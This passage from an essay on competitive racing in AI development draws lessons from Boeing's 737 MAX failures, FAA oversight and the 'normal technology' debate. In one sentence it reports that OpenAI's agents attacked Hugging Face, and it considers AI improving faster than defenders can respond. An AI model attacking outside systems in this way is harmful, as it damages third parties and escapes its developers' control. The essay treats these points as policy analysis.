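With x at 50 percent, T is 18 months. Halving x to 25 percent adds only about four months, because computing power keeps growing and a slower company has more of it later. To reach 69 months, x has to fall to roughly 0.06 percent. Such a rule would be close to a ban at first, but computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by the end that share would exceed all the computing power the company had at the start.

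One company that adopted the limit alone would achieve much less, since its rivals would slow down only partly. The only other way Gan finds to end the contest is for all the companies to publish their capability findings at once, so that nobody can get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

### Aviation and Boeing

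In 2020, Will Hunt, then a researcher with the University of California, Berkeley's AI Security Initiative, studied whether competition was producing a race to the bottom in aviation, where a mistake can kill hundreds of people. He interviewed people in the industry and examined how companies were using AI and other automation. According to Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, the study found a gentle race to the top on safety, and little evidence that competition would overwhelm it. Companies were using AI to plan routes and predict maintenance but keeping it away from the flight controls, and military aviation was even more cautious.

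Gupta's summary gives several reasons. Regulators set very high standards, and companies share information about their mistakes. A crash also frightens passengers away from the whole industry, so companies discourage one another from competing on safety. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

Hunt also described a drawback of this caution in Fortune (2020), explaining that aircraft certification examines every possible input and output, which is impractical for many AI models. Companies knew new rules were coming and were reluctant to invest before seeing them. Regulation was therefore slowing AI down even where AI might have made flying safer. People who favour rapid deployment make the same complaint about robotaxis.

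Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had already crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The study treated the backlash against Boeing as evidence of how heavily the industry punishes mistakes. About two weeks after Gupta's summary, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published their account of why the planes had crashed, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It describes how "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's new A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* quotes aviation subcommittee chair Rick Larsen on the countdown clocks that managers installed in conference rooms.

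Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down by itself. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle of its wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. In both crashes that sensor was faulty. Boeing expected pilots to correct any malfunction, much as Uber relied on its safety driver, yet most pilots did not know the software existed. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, rather than the four assumed in federal guidelines. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, about that result. In 2016, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the agency.

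This is strong evidence against the broader version of Hunt's finding, because MCAS was automation and competition helped rush it into service. The narrower finding, that companies were not rushing AI into flight controls, still stands. The case is discouraging for AI developers because Boeing took the shortcut even though it needed approval before it could sell the plane, its customers were expert buyers, and a crash was certain to be public.

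A later Boeing accident is weaker evidence about competition. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) attributes the accident to Boeing's management of its factory workers and the FAA's weak supervision, and does not mention competition. But the accident does suggest that two crashes, enormous losses and years of scrutiny had not fixed the company.

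The FAA's response since then has been more patient than China's robotaxi freeze. It limited 737 MAX production and raised the limit from 38 planes a month to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). It also took over the final safety approvals for new 737 MAX planes in 2019 and did not fully return them until July 2026, after its inspectors and Boeing's had alternated weeks for months and reached similar findings. A law passed after the crashes also delayed the next version of the plane, which the FAA approved that August (AFP, 2026, *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*). An AI regulator could similarly limit a developer's training runs after an incident and relax the limit as outside tests confirmed the developer's own, but it would first need inspectors who could carry out those tests.

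### Can ordinary institutions cope?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mostly by how quickly people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but people still have to run the clinical trials. They think existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They also criticise people who defend the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans". That safety claim is fair only for Waymo's record on city streets.

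If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of AI adoption, the robotaxi record is a fairly good guide to frontier AI. Harm would arrive gradually as hospitals, banks and other customers adopted AI, and courts and regulators could respond to each failure, as they did to Uber's and Cruise's. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls AI a "normal" technology, but this does not mean a minor one, since they also apply the word to electricity and the internet.

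The objection is that some AI dangers can arise before customers adopt the technology. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although no hospital or bank had adopted them. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that society should prepare for failures instead of relying on developers to prevent them all. They call resilience the most neglected defence. Better computer security would have protected Hugging Face whether the attacker was a person or an AI. It would do much less against an AI system that was improving faster than defenders could respond.

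People who think AI racing is worse in kind expect that sort of acceleration. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on an online forum, argues that the normal-technology view is popular mainly because people, including the reply's author, want it to be true. That may explain why the view is popular, but it isn't evidence that the view is wrong.

The disagreement depends largely on whether AI can take over AI research, which researchers can test. Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. The team agrees that AI has improved rapidly on tasks that, unlike these projects, have answers that are easy to check. It plans to repeat the tests regularly with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, Gan's three-month finish will become more plausible, and the years that regulators had to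 learn from Uber and Cruise will be a poor guide to how long they will have with AI.
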